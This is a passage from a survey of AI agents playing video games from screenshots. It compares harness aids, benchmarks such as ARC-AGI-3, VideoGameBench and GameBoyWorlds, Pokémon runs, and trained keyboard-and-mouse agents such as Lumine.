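| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 114.2 | 107.1 | 115.3 | 113.3 |
| GPT-4o | 70.4 | 107.0 | 73.3 | 106.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.8 | 102.5 | 66.3 | 108.2 |
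| Llama 4 Maverick | 44.6 | 98.1 | 73.7 | 106.0 |

The last three models gained between 37 and 54 points from memory, but this only raised them from far below random play to about the level of random play. Memory seems to have stopped them from repeating some mistake, but there is little sign that it made them good at the game.

It is also unclear whether memory caused the improvement. Because o3 writes the reflections, GPT-4o received advice from a much stronger player along with the record of its own moves. A run with the record but no reflections would separate the effect of memory from the effect of o3's advice.

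### Stored screenshots

In *VISTA*, Han, Hu and colleagues (2026) describe a harness that keeps every frame the game has shown and lets the model look at any of them again. They tested it mainly on a set of turn-based puzzle games described in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a report by the ARC Prize Foundation. Each game takes place on a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells. The player presses one of a few keys or clicks on a cell, and has to work out both the rules and the goal.

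The score compares the agent with people who are new to the game. If the human baseline for a level is *h* actions and the agent takes *a*, the level scores (*h*/*a*)², up to 115%. An agent that takes twice as many actions as the baseline therefore scores 25% on that level. Unfinished levels score zero, later levels count for more, and no game can score above 100%. Only moves in the game count as actions, so an agent can study old frames without losing points.

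After each action, VISTA shows the model the final frame as an image of 512 × 512 pixels. It stores that frame unaltered, along with any animation frames that came before it. To look back, the model lists the turns and regions it wants, and a tool returns enlarged images of them together. In one game, after the board reset, the model retrieved four frames from the previous 22 turns to reconstruct the map. Another tool returns the exact colours of chosen pixels as numbers. The model cannot write programs, but it keeps two text files, one for what it has learned about the game and one for its current plans.

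With VISTA, Claude Opus 5.0 completed all 25 public games with a score of 100, using 7,302 actions compared with a human baseline of 17,135. The same model scored 40.68 in the ARC Prize Foundation's official harness, but the two setups differed in much more than their treatment of old screenshots. The official harness supplied each frame as a grid of numbers, set tighter limits on actions and time, and deleted the oldest turns once the history grew too long. The model also ran at a lower reasoning effort there.

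For GPT-5.6 Sol, Han and colleagues made the changes one after another. Each row of the table keeps the changes above it.

| Harness | Score |
|---|---|
| Official harness with number grids | 13.33 |
| Images instead of grids | 47.32 |
| Higher limits on actions and time | 51.66 |
| One continuous conversation, summarised when it gets too long | 65.82 |
| Two files of notes | 70.05 |
| Stored frames and the tool for inspecting them | 94.10 |
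| Exact pixel colours | 99.00 |

The image tools account for the last 29 points, about a third of the total rise, though even this share depends on the order in which the changes were made. The step that introduced stored frames also stopped the harness from sending up to seven frames after every action, so some of its 24-point gain may come from a less crowded prompt. In AtariBench, old frames in the prompt sometimes led models to report an object's earlier position as its current one. VISTA's model sees old frames only when it requests them, and each is labeled with its turn number.

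The largest step, from grids to images, may mostly reflect a gain in memory rather than perception. A number grid takes about 4,000 tokens and an image about 308. If every turn produces seven frames, a history of 175,000 tokens holds about six turns as grids and about 80 as images. When Han and colleagues put number grids into the complete VISTA harness, the score stayed about the same, so the model could evidently read the grids when it had other ways to remember. The step from grids to images is also not a clean comparison, because the official score came through a different connection to the model.

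The image tools clearly improved results on BabyVision, a set of visual puzzles that each consist of a single picture and so involve no history. On 39 questions about mazes and tangled lines, GPT-5.6 Sol answered 41.0% correctly in one look and 63.2% when it could enlarge regions and read pixels. The original picture contained everything it needed, so the gain came from examining that picture again in more detail.

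In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) ran VISTA with two weaker models on the same 25 games. Their baseline was an ordinary coding harness that also supplied images. The table gives the average number of levels completed per game, out of an average of 7.3.

| Harness | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.6 Terra |
|---|---|---|
| Coding harness with images | 4.2 | 1.1 |
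| VISTA without notes | 4.5 | 3.5 |
| VISTA | 5.4 | 4.6 |
| VISTA with self-written tools | 6.2 | 4.8 |

VISTA's image tools and stored frames helped GPT-5.6 Terra a lot but Claude Opus 4.8 very little. Notes improved each model's result by about one level.

### Games outside the public set

VISTA's score of 100 comes only from the 25 public games, which Han and colleagues also used to compare settings such as image size and history length. Three full runs with GPT-5.6 Sol scored between 98.90 and 99.23, so luck does not explain the high scores. However, the models came out after the games, and Han and colleagues cannot rule out that the games were in the training data. Rodionov (2026), in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models*, likewise treats other harnesses' scores near 100 as evidence about the public set alone.

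The ARC Prize Foundation keeps another 110 games hidden, but Han and colleagues report no score on them. It is unclear whether the hidden games are harder than the public ones. The foundation's April 2026 report describes the hidden games as significantly harder, while its current testing policy describes the public games as harder than the 55 hidden games used for its leaderboard. The official scores fit the report's description. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3 on the public games and 7.8 on the leaderboard, and Claude Opus 5.0 scored 40.68 and 30.2.

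Mixing scores from the two sets can reverse a ranking. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3 with OpenAI's own settings, below the 40.68 that Claude Opus 5.0 had scored. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol beat Claude, but it compared that 38.3 with Claude's 30.2 from the other set.

A later model played hidden games almost perfectly without VISTA's image tools. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra at its highest effort setting scored 62.7% on hidden games when it could carry forward only its own notes. It scored 98.6% when the harness also kept its private reasoning and summarised long conversations. At the second-lowest effort setting, the same change raised its score from 17.5% to 98.0%. Both harnesses let the model learn the same facts about each game, so the gain came from better memory. It is larger than the gain from VISTA's stored frames.

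The best evidence that VISTA works outside ARC-AGI-3 comes from GameWorld. Han and colleagues gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same tools and a short, general prompt, and it played with the keyboard and mouse. It averaged 79.3% progress over three runs, well above GameWorld's novice human player and about three percentage points below the expert. The same model did substantially worse in GameWorld's own harness. VISTA was not built around these games, although they were also public before the model came out.

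### Programs that play the game

VISTA's model makes every move itself. *Can Vision-Language Models Synthesize Executable Game-Playing Programs?* (Tong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) instead has a model write a program that plays on its own. Its benchmark, PlayScriptBench, has 16 browser games, including *Flappy Bird*, *Tetris* and Minesweeper. The program receives only screen images and sends key presses and clicks. Because it runs without the model, it can react to every frame.

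The model produces the program in four stages:

1. **Explore:** The model writes a short script that tries the controls and takes screenshots. A second query summarises what happened.
2. **Perception:** The model writes its own detector, and the benchmark checks the detector's output against correct values.
3. **API construction:** The model writes functions that answer useful questions about this output, such as where the nearest obstacle is. The benchmark compares the answers with those of a reference version.
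4. **Strategy:** The model writes the part that chooses the moves, and the benchmark runs it in the game.

StarBench gave its agents a detector that people had trained. Here the model has to build its own, but the main strategy score does not use it, because by default the benchmark gives the last-stage program a correct detector and correct functions. With these, the 13 models averaged 0.335 on a scale where 0 is the worst result of any tested model in a game and 1 is the best. A high score does not necessarily mean good play, since even the best programs in *Flappy Bird* averaged one point.

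Tong and colleagues also ran two models' programs with the models' own detectors, and had one of the models play step by step.

| Method | GPT-5.6 Luna | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|
| Program with the supplied detector | 0.255 | 0.600 |
| Program with the model's own detector | 0.013 | 0.052 |
| Model chooses each action from a screenshot | Not tested | 0.357 |

Tong and colleagues acknowledge that the program beats step-by-step play only when it has the supplied detector. When both methods start from pixels, step-by-step play scores almost seven times as much. The program's advantage is that it needs far fewer queries. It takes five per game however often it plays, while step-by-step play takes about 214 for a single game.

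PlayScriptBench's "Joint" score also overstates how well the models' complete programs perform. It multiplies the accuracy of the model's own detector and functions by the strategy score the model obtained with supplied ones. GPT-5.6 Luna's Joint score is 0.134, about ten times what its complete programs achieved, and Qwen 3.6 Plus's is 0.265, about five times what its complete programs achieved.

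GPT-5.6 Luna's detectors extracted 79% of the values correctly, but a program cannot use judgement to compensate for the remaining errors. In *Doodle Jump*, GLM-4.6V's detector was 85% accurate but failed on some frames, such as the game-over screen, and every function that relied on it then crashed. Other models guessed the colour of an object instead of measuring it, or mixed up the order of the colour channels. A model that looks at each frame might recover from such an error, but a program repeats it 60 times a second.

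Self-written code worked much better for Wang and colleagues. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, GPT-5.6 Terra had to compare small symbols and misread their size. With ordinary VISTA, it cleared one of six levels in 1,415 actions. When it could write tools, it wrote one that compared the symbols pixel by pixel, and it cleared all six levels in 256 actions. But in another game, the same model cleared four levels without self-written tools and only one with them.

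Two differences probably explain why code did better on ARC-AGI-3. Its frames are clean grids, which are far easier to analyse than animated browser games. Terra could also compare a tool's output with the screen and write a better tool, and it ran its tools about 200 times per game. PlayScriptBench runs each stage only once, apart from retries for syntax errors, so a model cannot revise its program after it loses.

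Neither kind of program revealed hidden state. Both added computation, and the one in PlayScriptBench also took over the acting.

### Where assistance begins

A harness that deletes an agent's history makes the game harder than it is for a person, because people remember what they saw a minute ago and many take notes. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) objects to the official harness for this reason. The harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old turns raised its score on the public games from 13.3 to 38.3. OpenAI argues that tests should use the settings that developers use in practice.

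The objection to such help is that a harness can contain its designers' understanding of the game. The ARC Prize Foundation demonstrated this with a harness that replays recorded human moves and scores 100 on every public game without any contribution from the model. A less extreme harness, which researchers built while looking at three of the games, raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game and left it at 0% on another. Neither of these two games was among the original three, so the example shows that transfer to unseen games is uneven, whereas the foundation concludes that gains from such harnesses don't carry over to them.

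Wang and colleagues found stronger evidence for the concern in ordinary command-line tasks. They had Claude Opus 4.6 improve its own harness on one set of tasks and then tested it on others. The model's success rate rose from 63.3% to 64.5%, but it was only 63.0% when the model had twice as many rounds to revise the harness.

The comparison with people depends on what aids the people had, so it does not settle the matter. ARC Prize notes that its human testers had no scratch pad and could not run code. Notes therefore give an agent an aid the testers lacked, but they may also make up for memory that every tester had and the agent lacks. ARC Prize now reports results from its two harnesses separately. Its co-founder, François Chollet, told The Decoder that settings may differ between providers if the settings and costs are clear.

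The definition of direct control limits what the agent sees and how it acts, but not what it remembers. Stored screenshots and the agent's own notes can therefore reasonably be allowed in a direct-control track, if every agent has them and the designers wrote no advice about the games into the harness. Enlarging part of a screenshot also fits, since a person can lean closer to the screen. Reading exact pixel colours is a borderline case, because it replaces a small part of seeing with measurement.

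Text from the game's program fails the test, even when it describes only what is on the screen. Reflections written by a stronger model also fail. Pokémon harnesses that read the console's memory fail more clearly.

Self-written code is the hardest case. The model deserves credit for a detector it built from pixels, but not for one that people trained. Once the code is running, however, it interprets the images and, in PlayScriptBench, also plays the game. Most players would call that a bot. Its score is good evidence of how well the model can program a player, but much weaker evidence of how well the model itself can play.

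## Pokémon with and without access to the console's memory

Several AI models have finished a Pokémon game, but with very different amounts of help. In these role-playing games, the player explores a region, catches creatures called Pokémon and trains them to fight in turn-based battles. The usual goal is to win eight gym badges and then beat the Elite Four, a series of expert opponents. Slow thinking is only a small disadvantage because the action mostly stops until the player makes a move, and a player who loses a battle can normally carry on from the last healing centre. The games are difficult for an agent mainly because they are so long, and it has to find its way through towns, caves and mazes and remember what it has already tried over tens of thousands of moves.

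Researchers run the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. A harness can take screenshots from the emulator and can also read the console's memory, which holds the character's exact position, the state of the team and the layout of the map.

### Two streams with different aids

In 2025, David Hershey of Anthropic streamed Claude 3.7 Sonnet playing *Pokémon Red*. Hershey wanted to see how Claude handles work over a very long period, according to Engadget's *Claude isn’t a great Pokémon player, and that’s okay*. Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, set up a similar stream of Gemini 2.5 Pro playing *Pokémon Blue*, a nearly identical game.

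The table lists the aids in each harness. The Gemini entries are based on the developer's page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), and Google's technical report, *Gemini 2.5* (2025). For Claude, the entry on memory data is based on the simplified version that Hershey published as *Claude Plays Pokemon*. The other Claude entries are based on Qingze Hu's *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026) and Engadget's *Anthropic's Fable AI brings the capabilities of its unreleased Mythos model*.

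| Kind of help | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Marks on the screenshot | An overlay | A grid |
| Text from the console's memory | Position, team, money, badges and dialogue | Position, team and map details |
| Map of explored areas | None described | A text map that fills in during play |
| Finding the way | An automatic navigation tool | A second copy of Gemini that plans routes by reasoning |
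| Puzzles | None described | A copy of Gemini with instructions for boulder puzzles |
| Memory | A knowledge base that Claude maintains | A summary about every 100 actions |
| Criticism | A second copy of Claude | A second copy of Gemini, every 25 turns |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet took roughly 35,000 actions to get near the third gym. Gemini finished the game in 406 hours, according to Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*. *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 Follow-up* argues that other models' harnesses give them significantly more help than Claude gets. But the two 2025 harnesses gave different kinds of help. Claude had a tool for walking to a destination. Gemini had to choose the button presses itself, but it had a better map and more advisers. Because the models also differed, the results cannot show which aids mattered.

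Zhang also changed the harness during Gemini's first run, and once told Gemini that it had to talk to a certain character twice to get a key. The second run had no such interventions. Zhang asks readers not to treat the project as a benchmark.

Google ran different Gemini models in the same harness and found that the choice of model strongly affected progress. This is good evidence that the progress was not due to the harness alone, but it does not measure how much any of the aids contributed.

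### Claude and the boulder switches

Claude Opus 4.7 finished *Pokémon Red* in May 2026. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes how earlier versions failed. Opus 4.5 spent just over 50,000 steps in one office building because it kept ignoring a key card on the floor. Opus 4.6 reached Victory Road, the last cave before the Elite Four, in about 30,000 steps. It then stayed there for months, unable to finish a series of puzzles that require pushing boulders onto switches.

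The post attributes this to vision, since Opus 4.6 could not see the switches and Opus 4.7 could. A viewer who commented on the post disagrees, writing that Opus 4.6 often noticed that the tile looked different but dismissed it as an item or floor decoration, and once wrote down what a switch looked like but then deleted the note. If the viewer is right, the failure came largely from reasoning and memory, and a detector that labelled the tile "switch" would have hidden those weaknesses.

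Hershey had meanwhile changed the harness. Opus 4.7 could zoom in on parts of the screen, store screenshots and send longer series of button presses, but it no longer had a critic, and Hershey had removed some hints about the visuals. The zoom tool was apparently meant for the switches, but Opus 4.7 saw them without it. Opus 4.7 also had some luck, because early in the game it threw away the item that teaches Dig, a move that lets the player escape from a cave. Earlier versions had repeatedly lost progress because of Dig.

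Gemini's later runs also used less help. The same post reports that around March 2026, Gemini finished *Pokémon Blue* without the text map, the ready-made route and puzzle advisers, or data on which tiles are walkable. It could still write Python scripts to find paths, which raises the previous section's question about who deserves credit for self-written code.

### Jev's list of choices

Jev, which finished *Pokémon Red* in September 2026, picks from a list of choices and is not a language model. Its project page, Mathiesen's *Jev Plays Pokémon Red*, shows the odds it gives each option and acknowledges that Jev knew where to go next only because it had a guide. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that finishing the game took less than a week, with Claude Opus 5 coaching Jev through dead ends.

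Such a list already excludes most of what a player could do, so part of the decision is made before the player chooses. Comparing Jev with a random player like StarBench's, given the same lists and coaching, would show how much of the success came from Jev's choices.

### What Anthropic disclosed about Fable 5

Anthropic announced in June 2026 that Claude Fable 5 had finished *Pokémon FireRed*, a 2004 remake of *Pokémon Red*. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* calls the harness "minimal" and "vision-only". According to the caption of a time-lapse video, Fable 5 used only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the game state.

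The announcement does not describe the rest of the harness, including how the model remembered earlier play, how many buttons it could press per turn, and whether the game paused. It also omits the number of steps and attempts the model needed and the cost of the run. Fable 5 must have had some form of memory, since a whole playthrough is too long for one conversation. The same page describes notes kept in files for *Slay the Spire*, but not for *FireRed*. If the only additions were the model's own notes and summaries, the run counts as direct control.

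Hu built a harness to match this description and published the code and logs. On each turn, Fable 5 received one enlarged screenshot and its own notes, and could press buttons or rewrite the notes. Every 20 turns, the model wrote a summary that replaced the conversation. Playing a Chinese fan translation of *FireRed*, Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. It was on the way to the next area when the run ended at 2,000 turns.

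This supports Anthropic's account of the opening, but its account of most of the game remains unconfirmed. Hu also describes the game as running in real time while the model thinks, but it probably stood still between turns. The session lasted about 6 hours and 45 minutes while the game's clock advanced only 19 minutes, and according to the prompt, the game advances only when the model acts. Such pauses make little difference in Pokémon.

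The label "vision-only" is also unreliable. Of the nine open-source harnesses Hu examined, only one gave the model nothing but screenshots. Some developers claimed that the model sees only the screen, but their harnesses added coordinates from the console's memory to every prompt. In one harness, the screenshot never reached the model.

### VideoGameBench's fixed rules

VideoGameBench specifies the permitted interface in advance. Zhang and colleagues allow raw game frames and a basic description of the goals and controls. They forbid overlays, game-specific hints and any other extra information, even if it comes from the visible screen. An agent may keep written notes and see a few recent frames. The test set has seven public games, including *Pokémon Crystal*, and three secret ones, which researchers cannot build a harness around.

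The score is the share of each game that the agent completes. A program compares the screen with checkpoint images taken from videos of people playing, and measures progress by how far into the video the agent's furthest checkpoint appears. The best models in May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, averaged 0.48% across ten games. Each reached one checkpoint, 4.8% of the way through *Kirby's Dream Land*, and scored zero on the other nine games. In *Pokémon Crystal*, GPT-4o reached 0.9% and every other model scored zero.

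VideoGameBench Lite, a variant that pauses the game while the model thinks, had a best score of 1.6%, about three times the best score on the full benchmark. The increase may come entirely from averaging over fewer games. Lite has only three games from the test set, and a score of 4.8% in one and zero in the other two averages exactly 1.6%.

These scores are out of date. An April 2026 copy of Zhang and colleagues' leaderboard still lists only the 2025 results, with a top score of 0.48%. It also lists Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 0% instead of the 0.48% in the original results. A current model would very probably do better, at least in *Pokémon Crystal*, where reaching an early checkpoint would be enough to beat most of the listed models.

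### GameBoyWorlds and short tasks

An agent that plays fairly well but gets stuck early can score almost nothing on a benchmark that measures progress through a whole game. *GameBoyWorlds* (Ashok, Shen and colleagues, 2026) instead starts the agent at a chosen moment and gives it a short task, such as "Fish for a Pokémon". It has 500 tasks, 50 for each of ten games from five series. The agent receives only screen frames and can press only the four direction buttons, A, B and Start. People can complete all the tasks.

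Each model acts as both a supervisor, which divides the task into smaller goals and comments on failures, and an executor, which chooses one button at a time. Neither role gets game-specific instructions in its prompt. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the best average, at 49.3%. No model completed more than 22% of the tasks in *Deja Vu*, a point-and-click detective game, while GPT-5 mini completed 84% in *Bomberman Pocket*.

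Models did relatively well with menus but often failed to walk up to an object or character and interact with it. Ashok and colleagues used Claude Code to classify Gemini's failures and checked some of the labels by hand. Precise perception, timing, and lining the character up with its target caused consistent trouble. As in GameWorld, models still had problems with perception and timing when they played without a mouse.

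An agent can succeed on 49.3% of short tasks and still make almost no progress through a full game. If a game required ten such tasks in a row and allowed no retries, an agent that succeeds half the time would finish about once in 1,000 tries. Real games allow retries, but an agent that repeats the same mistake gains little from them.

Ashok and colleagues tested smaller, faster models, so their results do not support their conclusion that even frontier models cannot play through games like Pokémon without human-built aids. Anthropic had also announced Fable 5's run three months earlier. Karten and colleagues likewise called a harness with perception, memory, planning and action modules a prerequisite for any progress, after leading models without one completed effectively 0% of the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*. That conclusion no longer holds for the newest models either, since Fable 5 won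 a badge in Hu's run with memory and buttons alone.

### Walkthroughs in the training data

The internet has decades of guides to the older Pokémon games, and a model that has learned them knows where to go before it sees the first screen. Hu found clear signs of this in Fable 5's notes. On turn 78, the model wrote that its rival would choose Charmander and that it would have to collect Oak's Parcel in Viridian City. It did not receive the parcel until turn 219. Hu had instructed the model in the prompt not to rely on what it remembered about Pokémon, so such an instruction does not remove the advantage.

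The same model did much worse in Hu's run of *Pokémon Crystal*. In 763 turns, including restarts, it never got past the first route. Hu concludes that the model's fluency depends on how much detail it remembers about a game, rather than on vision. That is plausible, but one run of each game is not enough to establish it. The *Crystal* route has ledges that the player can jump down but not climb, and the model understood this rule but could not find the way around them. A stretch of map that is harder to read would produce the same result. In a later run, described in *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, the model again knew the region from training and progressed faster than in *FireRed*.

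GameBoyWorlds addresses the problem by using two fan-made games, *Pokémon Brown* and *Pokémon Prism*. When Ashok and colleagues asked frontier models how to progress through the official games, the answers were nearly perfect, but the models recovered less than 30% of the steps for the fan-made games. Ashok and colleagues then had Gemini 3.6 Flash play using a more elaborate harness, which helped with perception and navigation but did not read the console's memory.

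In *Pokémon Red*, the agent's first plan was to trigger a scene with Professor Oak by trying to leave town. Within 100 rounds it had got its first Pokémon, won a battle and reached the next city. In *Pokémon Brown*, it wandered around the starting town and never got a Pokémon. This may be partly because the player in *Brown* has to walk to a neighbouring town to get the first Pokémon. But the agent could not have learned its opening plan in *Red* from the screen.

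Knowledge of the game from training can help a model with any interface. Gemini's critic wrote a "Walkthrough" for the main model from what it had learned in training. *A year late, Claude finally beats Pokémon* attributes much of the first Gemini run's lead over Claude to one remembered fact, that the way out of Cerulean City is past a tree the player has to cut down. A model given only screenshots, without memory data or overlays, may still find its way by recalling such facts rather than by looking.

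### What a single playthrough can show

Fable 5's run, if it happened as Anthropic describes, shows that a model can finish *FireRed* from screenshots, but one success is not enough to estimate how often the model would succeed. Even if the published run was the only attempt, it rules out only success rates below 5% at the usual 95% confidence level. If there were other attempts, the run is weaker evidence about the success rate. An agent that finishes one run in ten has a 65% chance of finishing at least once in ten tries, and a video of its successful run would look the same as one from an agent that always succeeds.

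In a run without a time limit, even a weak agent may eventually finish if someone keeps paying for it, because the player can retry after most failures. The amount of play an agent needed is therefore more informative than whether it finished, but developers measure this in different ways. GPT-5 finished *Pokémon Red* in 6,470 steps and Gemini 3 Pro needed 173 hours for its run, and Karten and colleagues point out that these figures cannot be compared. Step counts for different Claude models are not directly comparable either, because Hershey let Opus 4.7 send more button presses per step. One viewer suspects that it needed more presses than Opus 4.6 to make the same progress.

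Counting game frames avoids that problem. *SpeedrunBench* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge of *Pokémon Blue* in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. The human record is about 40,435. All three models would score the same if the benchmark counted only whether they got the badge. However, a frame count excludes time spent thinking while the game is paused and does not correct for differences in what the harness supplies.

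Repeated runs show how much of a difference between results could be due to chance. Karten and colleagues ran models repeatedly through the opening of *Pokémon Emerald*, up to the first badge. All the models used the same harness, which supplied screenshots, some data about the team and a pathfinding tool. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours and 24 minutes on average, compared with 1 hour and 22 minutes for an average person. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 hours 25 minutes and 20 hours 45 minutes, so two single runs could differ threefold with the same harness.

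Karten and colleagues also put models into ordinary coding harnesses, where they tended to lose track of what they had already done in the game. This is better evidence that the harness matters than any comparison of public streams. But the harnesses differed in memory, tools and planning at once, so the comparison does not isolate the value of any single aid. To measure what access to the console's memory contributes, researchers would have to run the same model many times with and without it, keeping the model's notes, buttons and budget the same.

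Nobody has done this for a whole game, in large part because of the cost. Hu assumes that a person needs about 25 hours to finish *FireRed*. Hu's run of 2,000 turns cost $73.50 and covered 19 minutes on the game's clock. At that rate, one playthrough would take about 158,000 turns and cost $5,800, well above Hu's estimate of tens of thousands of turns and a low four-figure sum. Ten runs with the memory data and ten without would cost about $116,000.

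## Agents trained to use keyboard and mouse

The models in StarBench won no fights when playing from the screen, and those in LiveCraft solved none of the default tasks that way in real time. All were general-purpose models given instructions for the game but no training in it, so their failures could reflect either a limit of vision-language models or a lack of practice. Results from agents that learn from recorded play help distinguish between these explanations.

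Cradle (2024) was an early attempt to play commercial games with a general-purpose model that had not been trained for the task. The model received screenshots and controlled the keyboard and mouse. *GTAGym* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Cradle's harness had modules for planning, memory and reflection, and that the agent made progress in the main story of *Red Dead Redemption 2*, an open-world Western. The missions it completed take people about an hour.

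Cradle also used vision tools to interpret the screenshots, so its control was tool-assisted. This may be why later papers describe it differently. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* (2026) describes it as working entirely from screenshots. *APPRENTICE* (Zhou, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) groups it with agents that also receive text about the game's state and depend on heavy game-specific harnesses. Text that a tool extracts from a screenshot fits both descriptions, and it gives the agent no information about the game's state that isn't already on the screen.

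*Lumine* reports that such prompted agents act imprecisely, miss fine visual details and respond too slowly for real-time games. Cradle reasoned before every step and could not play in real time. It used models from 2024, so its results are weak evidence about current models.

### How Lumine plays

ByteDance's Seed research team presented Lumine in November 2025. The team built the agent by training Qwen2-VL-7B, a small open VLM, to play *Genshin Impact*, an open-world role-playing game with real-time combat.

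Lumine receives five screenshots per second and produces 30 keyboard and mouse actions per second, so each screenshot leads to a chunk of six actions, each lasting a thirtieth of a second. If the character is running towards a ledge, the model can hold W through all six actions and press the space bar in the fourth, starting the jump a tenth of a second into the chunk. An agent with only one action per screenshot could not time the jump that precisely. However, Lumine cannot react to anything that happens during a chunk until it receives the next screenshot.

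Agents that operate office software usually name a point on the screen, and the harness moves the cursor there at once. In a 3D game, the mouse often turns the camera, so the agent has to specify how far to move the mouse from its current position. Holding a key can also do something different from tapping it. Lumine's text output covers both uses of the mouse, as well as holding and tapping keys.

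At most steps, the model writes the next actions immediately. When needed, it first writes brief reasoning, for example about its next goal. It keeps up to 20 recent steps in its prompt, or about four seconds of play, and retains earlier reasoning as longer-term memory. The team also made the whole system 25.3 times as fast so that it could keep up with the game.

Training has three stages.

| Stage | Data | What the model learns |
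|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 1,731 hours of human play | Basic control of the game |
| Instruction following | 200 hours | To act on written instructions |
| Reasoning | 15 hours | To reason when necessary before acting |

Most of the data trains the model to act, and less than 1% trains it to reason. During the first stage, the model learned to interact with objects, then to fight and use menus, and then to navigate and handle the game's particular mechanisms. After the second stage, it succeeded in more than 80% of short tasks, lasting from ten seconds to several minutes.

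### From *Genshin Impact* to *Honkai: Star Rail*

Lumine completed the main story of Mondstadt, the first region of *Genshin Impact*, which takes people about five hours. It finished the first act about as efficiently as expert players. The other two acts were absent from the reasoning data but present in the 1,731 hours of human play, so the model was trained on human play of most of the missions it completed.

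Two further tests are better evidence of general skill. Lumine travelled to another region, Liyue, and completed a one-hour mission there without having trained on that content. With no additional training for either game, it also finished a 100-minute mission in *Wuthering Waves*, a similar game from another company, and the first chapter of *Honkai: Star Rail*, which takes about five hours.

Lumine's success in *Honkai: Star Rail*, the game also used in StarBench, shows that a VLM with only 7 billion parameters can learn to operate the game from the screen. This is evidence that such models are capable of direct control in principle, although the Lumine and StarBench results measure different things.

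A story chapter is mostly walking, talking and solving puzzles. Its fights are designed for new players, and a player who loses can try again, whereas StarBench consists only of fights and counts every defeat. Players can also switch on auto-battle during the story, so finishing the chapter is not in itself evidence of good combat decisions. Lumine might do well in StarBench's fights, but its performance in the chapter gives no basis for estimating a win rate.

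The comparison also does not isolate the effect of training, because Lumine receives far more frequent screenshots than StarBench's agents and sends actions in a different form. To measure that effect, researchers would have to run Qwen2-VL-7B in the same fights before and after training, with the same screenshots, controls and memory.

The transfer between games is also limited evidence that Lumine's skills generalize. HoYoverse makes both *Genshin Impact* and *Honkai: Star Rail*, and the two have much in common, including how they guide players through quests, so skills learned in one should be unusually useful in the other. The original Qwen model may also have learned about *Honkai: Star Rail* from the web, even though Lumine's training did not include it.

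*miHoYo develops AI model that can play complex games* (Sada, 2026) describes Gamer, a second, later agent that plays the game in a similar way. The game's developer built it with two universities. Gamer receives five screen images per second, but no data from the game's program, and sends keyboard and mouse commands. In the published footage, it follows characters, wins fights and completes quests and five mini-games. This supports the finding that the game is playable from the screen, but the footage was selected, so it does not show how often Gamer succeeds.

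### Lumine 2

*Lumine 2* (Zou, December 2026) extends the approach to many more games. It reports more than 10,000 hours of training data from 134 games, over five times as many hours as Lumine had. The agent plays from raw pixels in real time and runs alongside the game on a single consumer graphics card. It can draw on the last 24 seconds of play, compared with Lumine's four, and on a separate record covering several minutes.

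The agent finished the main story of *Cyberpunk 2077* in 23.7 hours and that of *Marvel's Spider-Man 2* in about 23. Zou describes it as the first agent to complete the whole main story of a modern big-budget game. It also completed *Phantom Liberty*, a *Cyberpunk 2077* expansion that was not in the training data. The expansion is a stricter test than the base game, which the model had apparently been trained on, but it has the same controls, menus and style of mission.

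For games outside the training data, such as *Phantom Blade Zero* and *Honkai: Star Rail*, the claim is only that Lumine 2 made "hours of meaningful progress", which is far short of finishing them.

Lumine 2 needed 14.3 hours for the Mondstadt story, while people need about five for the missions. It started with a fresh account, and a new player has to spend time outside the main story gaining levels before the later acts unlock, so the longer time does not necessarily mean that it played badly.

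As with the Pokémon runs, a completed game shows that the agent can succeed, but not how often it does. Faisal (2026), in *Open AI Agent Lumine 2 Beats Cyberpunk 2077 in 23.7 Hours*, points out that the published material doesn't give success rates for individual games or the number of retries. The completion times do limit how much time the agent can have lost to failed fights within a run, since they include that time.

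Zou concludes that low-level control is no longer the main bottleneck. The recurring failures involve memory and learning from experience during play. If this holds more widely, agents trained to use keyboard and mouse would now benefit less from a detector or a set of named actions than from a better record of what they have tried. However, the conclusion applies to a model with thousands of hours of practice with the controls, and may not hold for a general-purpose model.

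Training on some games can also make others easier to learn. *NitroGen* trained an agent on 40,000 hours of gameplay videos, and in unseen games its success rates were up to 52% higher, in relative terms, than those of models trained from scratch. The agent uses a gamepad, so this is evidence about transfer between games, not about keyboard and mouse control.

Training at this scale is not always worthwhile. *Off-the-Shelf Autonomous Agents for Game Playtesting* compares Lumine with its own testing agent, Buddy, which mainly reads the game's internal state. Lumine is better suited to testing fights that require quick reactions. Buddy needs no specially trained model, so a studio can assemble it from existing parts, even for a game that nobody outside the studio has played.

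### Teachers that read hidden state

Lumine learned from recorded human play, which is expensive to collect, while Apprentice, from November 2026, learns from expert programs. Zhou and colleagues wrote one for each of nine browser games, including *Pac-Man*, *Doodle Jump* and *Temple Run 2*. Each program reads the positions of objects directly from the game and follows fixed rules to choose a key press or mouse action.

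The agent, a version of Qwen3.5-4B, never receives that information. Its input consists of the current screenshot, the keys and buttons it is holding, its cursor position, and its previous observation and action. The game pauses after every 50 milliseconds of play, so the agent makes 20 decisions per second of game time but can take as long as it needs for each.

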